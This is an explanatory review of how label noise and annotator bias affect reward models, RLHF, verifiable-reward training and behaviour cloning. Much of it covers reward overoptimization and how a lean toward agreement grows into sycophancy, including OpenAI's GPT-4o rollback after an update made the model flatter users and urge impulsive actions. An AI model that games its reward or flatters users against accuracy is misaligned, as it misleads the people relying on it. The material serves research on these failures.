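In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues changed only the labels. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of outputs for 46,000 prompts, and the researchers either left the labels unchanged or made 25% of them wrong. Most of their learned reward models had 44 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The researchers optimized a language model both by keeping the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 outputs and by reinforcement learning.

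They compared single reward models with ensembles of five, which learned from the same labels but started from different random settings. An ensemble can score an output by the average of its five members' scores, by the lowest of the five, or by

average − λ · variance

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement among the members. When the system kept the highest-scoring output by the ensemble's average, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimization with clean labels but did see it with 25% noise. Using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty prevented it in both cases.

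With clean labels, ensembles also improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and with noisy labels by up to about 75%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. In reinforcement learning with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent over-optimization, and that penalty noticeably lowered output quality. The two cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01, which barely lowered quality.

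The five ensemble members disagreed more from the start when their labels were noisy. As the language model learned to raise their average score, the disagreement grew by about 2.5 times, which suggests the language model was finding outputs that one or two members overrated. An ensemble can catch these errors because they differ between members. If annotators all favour the same bad answers, the members will all learn the same mistake, and their scores won't differ enough to reveal it.

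Zhang, Jing and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a newer simulation. The gold score rose throughout optimization against a reward model trained on clean labels, but declined when the reward model was trained on noisy labels.

### Penalties, filters and corrected losses

A stronger KL penalty protected Coste and colleagues' system, though it had a drawback. When Gao and colleagues strengthened the penalty in DPO by raising β, however, the harm from noise did not shrink, and the win rate sometimes fell. This fits Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that the penalty in DPO does not limit how far training goes on a pair with a single label. Gao and colleagues also tried more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but it made the results significantly worse.

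Filtering out pairs with close gold scores worked better. The researchers calculated σ(gap) for each pair, where the gap is the difference between the two gold scores, and discarded pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which requires a gap of about 1.4, removed more than half the data. The win rate still improved consistently under stochastic and Gaussian noise, because those errors fall mainly on close pairs. Filtering did not help with random flips, which are equally common in close and clear pairs, because it left their rate unchanged. At a threshold of 0.99, too little data remained and every result got worse.

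The filter used the gold model's own scores, which a real filter would not have. A team working with human labels would have to estimate the gaps, probably with a reward model trained on the same flawed labels. Gao and colleagues' improvement is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what such a team would gain.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues built a filter that doesn't need gold scores. They train two reward models side by side, and each selects the pairs that the other learns from, keeping those in which it scores the recorded winner furthest above the loser. The table compares this filter with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, label smoothing, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for a known flip rate. The figures are average accuracies over tests on three datasets and RewardBench.

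| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 72.4% | 67.8% | 63.4% |
| Label smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Two reward models filtering for each other | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

Both adjusted losses helped at a 20% flip rate but did slightly worse than the standard loss at 40%. A possible theoretical explanation for the correction's result is that it divides by 1 − 2ε, which multiplies sampling error by five when the flip rate ε is 40%.

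The filter helped at every rate, even with no added flips, possibly because it removed mistakes that were already in the data. In a separate experiment on HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on the half of the pairs that were easiest to fit produced a better chatbot than one trained on all of them. However, this kind of filter removes hard-to-fit pairs whether the annotator made a mistake or sincerely disagreed with most others.

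### What a simulated judge leaves out

With a gold model, every pair has a right answer, but pairs judged by people often don't. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping the labels of a fixed share of pairs at random as the standard protocol, meant to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips represent noisy annotations well, but they are a poor substitute for sincere disagreement.

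A gold model may also be easier to learn from than a person. It is usually the same general kind of neural network as the reward model trained to imitate it, and has been trained on similar text, so the two may make similar mistakes. If both score an odd output too highly, the experiment would record it as an improvement. AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 judge matched people's choices well, but training on its labels still gave misleading results about how far optimization could safely go.

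Xu and colleagues also object to flipping labels at random, arguing that annotators are more likely to make mistakes on long or hard-to-read answers. Their version of DPO estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is, and the gap in scores. If the estimate exceeds one half, training can treat the recorded loser as the winner. They prove that the method recovers the result of training on clean labels if the estimated probabilities are right. These probabilities are hard to estimate, and Pan and colleagues still describe learning from such errors as an open problem.

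### Errors that depend on the content

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested such errors on simulated robots that learn to walk or run. A program compared clips of movement by their true reward, and the researchers then flipped 10% to 40% of its choices using several rules. One rule flipped choices between clips that looked alike. Another depended on how forcefully the robot moved its joints. A third flipped choices between clips that the current reward model was least able to distinguish. Other rules combined these or targeted a weakness of a particular learning method.

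The learner was RIME, which discards or reverses labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. The researchers compared eight kinds of content-dependent noise with random flips on three robots. At a 10% flip rate, content-dependent noise led to a lower score than random flips did in 20 of 24 comparisons. At 20%, 30% and 40%, it led to a lower score in 11, 18 and 16 of 24, respectively.

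Scores sometimes depended heavily on which labels were flipped. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the HalfCheetah robot scored 473. When the flips fell on the pairs that the reward model was least sure about, it scored 182. RIME has little chance of catching these errors, since a label cannot strongly contradict a prediction that is close to 50%. Other content-dependent errors did less harm than random ones. With 30% of labels flipped according to joint forces, the Walker robot scored 625, compared with 363 for random flips. Perhaps RIME could learn to recognise errors that followed such a simple pattern. Each figure averages only five runs, which often differed widely, so many of the smaller differences may be chance.

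Li and colleagues also ran three methods that have no defence against noise, and report that these beat RIME in most settings. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases with HalfCheetah, 63% with Walker and 56% with the four-legged Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result points to a weakness. RIME also had a higher average score than PEBBLE, one of the three undefended methods, in 54 of 84 cases across the seven kinds of content-dependent noise tested on both. It lost 18 of 28 cases with HalfCheetah and 12 of 56 with the other two robots. A defence designed for random flips can therefore do harm when errors follow a pattern, but in these comparisons it usually did not.

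The clearest example of mild errors comes from an AI judge. Li and colleagues had a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters compare images of a cart balancing a pole, and it chose wrongly 46% of the time. The system trained on its choices scored −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same rate (higher is better). Most of the AI judge's mistakes were between poles at nearly the same angle, and such mistakes teach the reward model little that is false. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit when errors fell on close pairs, perhaps because they measured win rate, which counts narrow and wide wins equally.

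This study also used no human annotators, and Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make each kind of error for future work.

### Labels from a hundred annotators

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model is less affected by label noise if it can represent several standards of judgment. The researchers took a hundred crowdworkers' comparisons of clips of simulated robots and flipped up to another 30% of the labels at random. Their model, also called PrefMoE, contains four sub-models, called experts, and a routing network that sets how much weight each one gets for a particular clip. The most similar model they compared it with, PrefMMT, has the same design but only one expert. They also adapted RIME to a fixed dataset.

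| Method | Score with the original labels | Score with 30% added flips | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefMoE, four experts | 84.3 | about 74 | 88% |
| PrefMMT, one expert | 77.4 | 57.0 | 74% |
| Adapted RIME | 67.3 | 59.8 | 89% |

RIME started lowest, largely because this version scores each moment of a clip separately, without accounting for how a movement unfolds. As errors were added, its performance held up proportionally as well as PrefMoE's, as expected, since the errors were the random kind RIME was designed for. Yuan and colleagues argue that RIME's filter throws away useful labels when the data is already good, but their evidence that this does serious harm is thin. On five robot-arm tasks, adapted RIME succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a simple reward model without a filter.

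In the most informative test, the researchers flipped no labels, kept the number of comparisons fixed, and varied how many people made them. With 10 annotators, a model with one expert did about as well as a model with four. With 100, PrefMMT's score fell sharply, while PrefMoE's barely changed. Variety among annotators thus hurt PrefMMT's single reward model.

PrefMoE does not resolve conflicts between people who want different things. Its routing network receives the clip but no information about the annotator, so when two people disagree about a clip, it still gets a single compromise score. The test also measures how well the robot does on the task's built-in reward, such as running fast without falling. A higher score means that the system recovered this shared goal from varied opinions, but the test does not measure whether the annotators would be happier with the result.

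### Wrong answers in the answer key

When language models learn from problems with checkable answers, a program rewards the model if its final answer matches a stored one. No annotator compares outputs, but people or other models wrote the stored answers, and some of them are wrong.

Two studies from 2025 suggested that incorrect rewards hardly matter. Shao and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems whose stored answers were all incorrect, and its accuracy on a standard test came within 5% of that achieved by training on correct answers. Lv and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random and still saw large gains. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes both conclusions.

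Zhu and Kang first checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' supposedly incorrect answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and removed any "incorrect" answer that matched, which excluded 16.4% of the data. They describe at least 16% of the original set as correct, but their procedure can't establish that minimum, because GPT-5 Pro may have listed some wrong answers as valid. This doesn't matter for their purpose, since mistakenly removing a few wrong answers only makes the dataset smaller.

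After the cleaning, a model trained only on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on the same test than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, so it had learned no mathematics from the wrong answers. When the researchers used random numbers as the stored answers, the model performed worse after training than before.

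Smaller amounts of noise did less harm than the paper's title suggests. With 10% of the stored answers wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points, and it grew to 9.8 points at 100%. With comparisons, the loss jumps near 50% because a wrong label reverses a choice between two options. There is no such jump here, because a wrong stored answer moves the reward from the right answer to one particular wrong answer. In these experiments the wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give, so it found them easily. It earned 149% more reward on the noisy data than on the clean data and converged on its existing mistakes sooner.

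The dispute with Lv and colleagues is partly about what counts as noise. They flipped the reward for each attempt independently, so a model that attempts a problem 16 times gets a mixture of right and wrong rewards, and the right ones prevail on average. Errors in answer keys are different, because a wrong entry causes all 16 attempts to be misjudged in the same way, so both results can be true.

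Zhu and Kang also tested five algorithms meant to improve on the basic training method, with half of the stored answers wrong. None was consistently better than the basic method, and all stayed 3 to 7 points below what it achieved with clean data. One of the five uses a mathematical correction for noise that assumes errors are independent, and it failed even though the researchers gave it the true noise rate.

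For natural errors, they used BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with human-written database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected version. On a test set that others had already corrected, the models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. The noise-correcting algorithm again did not consistently improve results, and it made them significantly worse for one model.

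## When annotators' errors lean the same way

Random errors weaken the preferences in a dataset, but errors that all favour one kind of answer can reverse them. Suppose careful annotators would choose a correct answer over a flattering one 55% of the time. If random errors swap the winner and loser in 18% of comparisons, the correct answer still wins 53% of the time. Now suppose instead that haste makes annotators switch to the flattering answer in 18% of the cases where they would have chosen the correct one, and never the other way round. The correct answer then wins only 45% of the time, so the dataset favours flattery, even though these errors change only about 10% of the labels, compared with 18% for the random errors.

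### How a small lean grows

In the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% preference for flattery is a score gap of 0.20. The exponential solution then magnifies the gap. If a share p of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and flattery adds Δ to an answer's score, the share after training is

p · exp(Δ/β) / (p · exp(Δ/β) + 1 − p)

The table gives this share for a model that starts out flattering the user in 10% of its answers.

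| How often annotators choose flattery | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% | 99.7% |

Other differences in quality do not weaken the effect if they are equally common among flattering and non-flattering answers, because they then raise both groups' probabilities by the same average factor. The table shows the outcome that optimization moves toward, which a particular chatbot may not reach.

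Random label flips cannot make flattery grow this way. If annotators are indifferent to flattery, the labels favor the flattering answer 50% of the time with or without flips, and its share of responses stays at 10%. If annotators choose the correct answer over the flattering one 55% of the time, randomly flipping 20% of the labels narrows the reward gap between the two answers from 0.20 to 0.12. At β = 0.1, training then cuts flattery from 10% of responses to 3%, compared with 1.5% without the flips.

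A reward model learns a shared bias more reliably from a larger dataset. Suppose annotators prefer the flattering response 55% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of that percentage is five points, so a reward model could easily miss the preference. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, and the reward model will learn the preference almost exactly.

### When optimization increases agreement

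Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward model increases it. (They write β for the reciprocal of the KL weight, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimization.)

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let g be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that does not. The exponential solution changes the share of agreeing answers by

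Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over them. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have the larger average value of exp(r/β). If m₁ is that average for agreeing answers and m₀ the average for correcting ones, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

With a 55% preference for flattery and β = 0.1, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and the formula gives the rise from 10% to 45%.

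Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, and they conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. But strong optimization can still amplify the flattery. At β = 0.05, m₁ is 55 times m₀, so a model that starts out flattering in 1% of its answers ends up flattering in 36%.

The condition is simpler when optimization is weak, meaning β is large. Then exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference between the average score of agreeing answers and that of correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. They relate it to annotators' choices by taking every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer and averaging the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. If annotators' choices follow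 the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward gap.

When log-odds are averaged, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the agreeing answer contains a blatant error and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model on average scores correction higher than agreement.

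However, the mean gap is a guide only to weak optimization. Stronger optimization can avoid the blatantly wrong answers that pulled the average down and favour the other agreeing answers, which still score 0.41 above the corrections. In this example, training reduces agreement only when β is above about 10. At β = 1, agreement rises from 10% to 13%, and at β = 0.1 it rises to 85%. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a few corrections with very high scores stop agreement from growing once optimization is strong enough.

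Real choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for error. If all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions are wrong by ε on average, the mean gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points subtracts 0.22. This removes the guarantee for a 55% preference, though the reward model may well still learn that preference.

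### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken guess or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user's view and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score.

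The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. A reward model with no bias toward agreement would also score the wrong answer higher on some questions if it could not reliably identify the right one. Shapira and colleagues could have separated such errors from a bias toward the user by scoring similar answers to the same questions without the user's guess, but they do not report that comparison. They acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may also have produced differences in style, such as a more encouraging tone, and that they did not control for length or sentiment.

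They then tested whether the scores predict behaviour. They split the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average score, sampled N answers to each prompt from a different language model, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This result was nearly guaranteed mathematically, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's.

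Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, with

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

In the flattery example, λ is 0.20, which exactly cancels the annotators' lean. The paper proves that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping agreement from rising above its starting level, but it includes no experiment that trains a model with the penalty. The penalty needs a program that can recognise both a false belief and an endorsement of it, and optimization could exploit that program's mistakes. The paper cites a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy, though that experiment selected among sampled answers and did not retrain the model.

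The reason annotators would favour agreement is also unsettled. They may like a supportive tone even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that if shared mistakes are a major cause, the lean towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

### How strongly people favour agreement

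Sharma, Tong and colleagues present the best-known evidence from human annotators in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the annotators' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

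All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Its effect was therefore at most about as large as the 55% preference in the worked example. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning, so the two effects oppose each other when the user is wrong.

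But agreeing with a user is often right, and Sharma and colleagues' feature does not distinguish users' true beliefs from their false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction by using an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The paper compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones in three datasets.

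| Dataset | Winner agreed more | Both agreed equally | Winner agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, because the first column exceeds the last by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. But these gaps are small mostly because of ties. When one answer agreed more, annotators chose it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. If a 59% preference were entirely due to agreement, strong optimization could make it very large. Agreement probably isn't the only cause, though, because the comparison doesn't control for the answers' other qualities.

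They also conclude that the preference is concentrated where agreement is appropriate, but the evidence is mixed. On valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. On false or unjustified claims about morals and relationships, it was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, the largest margin they list. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users of a public website who judge answers to their own prompts, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. However, the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, so the contrast cannot confirm the conjecture.

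### What happens when models train on the lean

Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was trained partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed each one. The reward model scored these answers above a correction that gave no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

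Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the false answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to help pick each false answer from 4,096 attempts. It resembles late training, when optimization has already found the most convincing wrong answers.

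Optimizing for a reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues measured how often a model praised work because the user liked it, changed a factual answer to match the user's guess, or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Biased praise and repeated mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, repeated mistakes and changed answers decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons cannot be its only source.

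They also asked what a better reward model could have achieved. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the answers selected using Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. Adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation improved the reward model's choices, so it had some information about the truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

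Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled test of growth during training, though with AI judges instead of people. They chose 20 admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a language model write two sets of grading instructions for each, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. Some of the instructions for the admirable values explicitly rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set.

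| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when judges emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

After 1,000 steps, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the emphasised values and 36.9% with their opposites. The rate was higher with the emphasised value in all 20 cases, and the difference was still growing. It is far smaller than the exponential solution would give for a clear preference, so the idealised figures are not forecasts. The researchers had also picked values likely to cause the problem. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

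### Length and familiar wording

A preference for longer answers can grow in the same way. Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. Suppose also that annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when the two differ by 100 words. If the preference grows steadily with length, each extra word adds 0.002 to the score. The exponential solution then raises the average length by 0.002 × 100² / β. At β = 0.1, this is an increase of 200 words, from 300 to 500, with no improvement in quality.

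Lambert lists length among the common biases, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators often disagree about it. Where their preferences cancel out, the average bias is small and so is the growth. Length also makes sycophancy harder to measure. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the false answers beat corrections without explanations far more easily than corrections with them, so part of the 95% reflects a preference for detail.

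Annotators may also favour text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, connect this to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few answers when many would do. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read statements as more truthful. The researchers express the idea as

r = r_true + w · log π_ref

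where r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is its probability under a model that has not yet had any feedback training, and w is the weight annotators give to familiarity.

Researchers estimated w, the weight annotators give to more probable text, from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer that annotators had rated equally correct. They tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a language model also got the higher helpfulness rating, and found w = 0.57 ± 0.07 using one model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more probable ones may have been clearer.

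Substituting this reward into the exponential solution gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + w/β) · exp(r_true/β)

so familiarity raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than one. With w = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If two jokes are equally good and one starts out twice as likely, the trained model tells it about 104 times as often.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect for long answers. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates w from the log-probability per token (a word or part of one), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If annotators respond to average familiarity, the power for an answer of T tokens is 1 + w/(Tβ). That is still 6.7 for one token but only 1.06 for 100 tokens, where the ratio of 104 falls to about 2.1. A liking for familiar text would then do little to explain why a chatbot keeps writing the same story, though it could still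 explain why a chatbot keeps naming the same American state.

Measurements also suggest that lost variety has more than one cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After DPO, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, though such agreement can be desirable for factual questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the training stage that reduces variety most differs between model families. In some, it is supervised fine-tuning, which happens before any comparisons are used. Some models give more varied answers than the people they should resemble.

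Training also doesn't erase the variety completely. *Verbalized Sampling* describes asking a model for five answers with their probabilities. People rated the variety of the resulting jokes at 3.01 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.83 for asking for one joke at a time. Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes at once, which scored 2.93 without the probabilities.

Annotators who prefer familiar answers are not necessarily making a mistake. Each may sincerely prefer a well-known joke, for example. The harm appears when millions of users get the same joke, and comparisons between two answers do not record that harm.

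### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

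The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's account matches the mechanism in the theory, in which a modest preference for agreement has little effect while a stronger signal opposes it, but a larger one when the balance of rewards changes.

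The case is limited evidence about the cause because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, but it did not publish a test that removed them one at a time. Memory could have contributed without any bias in training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any retraining. The ratings in OpenAI's case also came from users judging single answers, not from paid annotators comparing two.

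The rollback is better evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against relying on annotators in both ways.

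### Errors from shared working conditions

Annotators' errors can also lean the same way because of how annotators feel while working. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could shift what annotators reward, whatever the user believes. For example, an annotator who has spent the morning reviewing violent posts might choose a warm, immediately comforting answer over a measured one they would have preferred when rested.

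In this model, an answer's score depends on both its content and the annotator's state s, and the reward model learns from choices averaged over all the states in the data. If states vary independently around a normal level, their effects act like random noise, but if most annotators are under strain for months, the average shifts.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If n annotators' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent annotators. With a correlation of 0.05, the average of 1,000 annotators is only as precise as that of about 20 independent annotators.

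Agreement checks do not reveal this change in judgment. Suppose 80% of rested annotators choose the answer that sends the ibuprofen user to a pharmacist, but only 20% do so at the end of a hard week. Two annotators from the same group agree 68% of the time in either case. Asking people to repeat a comparison later in the same shift would not help much, because they would be working under the same conditions. Discarding annotators who often disagree with the majority could make matters worse, since during a hard week it would remove the ones who had kept their usual judgment.

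Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but have not measured the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, not people who compare chatbot answers, although some workers may do both jobs. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, inconsistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful. This shows that unreliable annotators can also lean in one direction, but not that working conditions cause either problem. Public datasets often record when an annotator made a choice, but rarely how long they had been working, whether they had taken a break, or what they had read beforehand.

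## Copying human demonstrators

Noise in comparisons affects a system's behaviour through a score, whereas behaviour cloning trains the system to copy the demonstrators' actions directly. Each action the system takes changes the situation it faces next, so one mistake can do harm well beyond the step where it happens. How much harm it does depends largely on whether the recordings show how to recover.

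### Compounding error

Suppose a robot has learned to bring a peg to a hole in 100 steps, and at each step it has a 1% chance of making a move the demonstrator would not have made. If it recovers at once, each slip costs one step, and the robot spends 100 × 0.01 = 1 step off course on average. Now suppose that a slip takes the peg somewhere no recording covers, and the robot never recovers. At step t the robot is on course only if it has avoided slipping t times in a row. With H for the length of the task and ε for the chance of a slip, the average number of steps off course is

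sum over t from 1 to H of (1 − (1 − ε)^t)

For this robot the sum is about 37.

| Chance of a slip per step | Recovery | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | At once | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | Never | 1.3 | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| 1% | At once | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | Never | 10.9 | 37 | 114 |

When a robot copying human demonstrators rarely slips, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the average number of steps spoiled. The robot has twice as many chances to slip, and each slip spoils, on average, twice as many of the remaining steps.

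Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states their bound for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. If each step is worth at most one point, the loss is at most of the order of

min(H, εH²)

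where ε is now the copy's error rate in situations the demonstrator visits. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, εH² is 10, about twice the 4.9 in the table. For ε = 1% it is 100, the whole task, so the bound offers no reassurance at all.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the robot never recovers from a slip. If it needed five steps to recover from each slip, a robot with a 1% error rate would spend about five steps in 100 recovering.

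### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth in errors often disappears. They measure the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, whereas the older analysis counts errors step by step.

Imagine the robot and the demonstrator starting from the same position. Until they first disagree they face the same situations, so it makes no difference which of them is moving the arm. The chance of a disagreement somewhere along the demonstrator's path therefore equals the chance of one along the robot's own path. Training data come from the demonstrator's path, so they provide evidence about this chance directly. After the first disagreement, the robot can lose at most the total reward for the task, R. With n recorded runs, the shortfall is at most

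8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of different policies the learner can choose from. H does not appear. If inserting the peg earns one point however long it takes, the bound is the same for a short task and a long one. If every step earns a point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

This is consistent with the example of the robot that never recovers. A 1% chance of slipping at each step gives a 63% chance of slipping somewhere in 100 steps. If training reduced the chance of slipping at any point in the run to 1%, the robot would lose at most one step on average. According to Foster and colleagues, longer tasks don't necessarily require more demonstrations to reach that level.

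The result holds only if the learner minimizes the log loss, the usual loss in behaviour cloning, and one of its available policies matches the demonstrator exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows with H, and the quadratic growth returns when every step contributes to the total reward.

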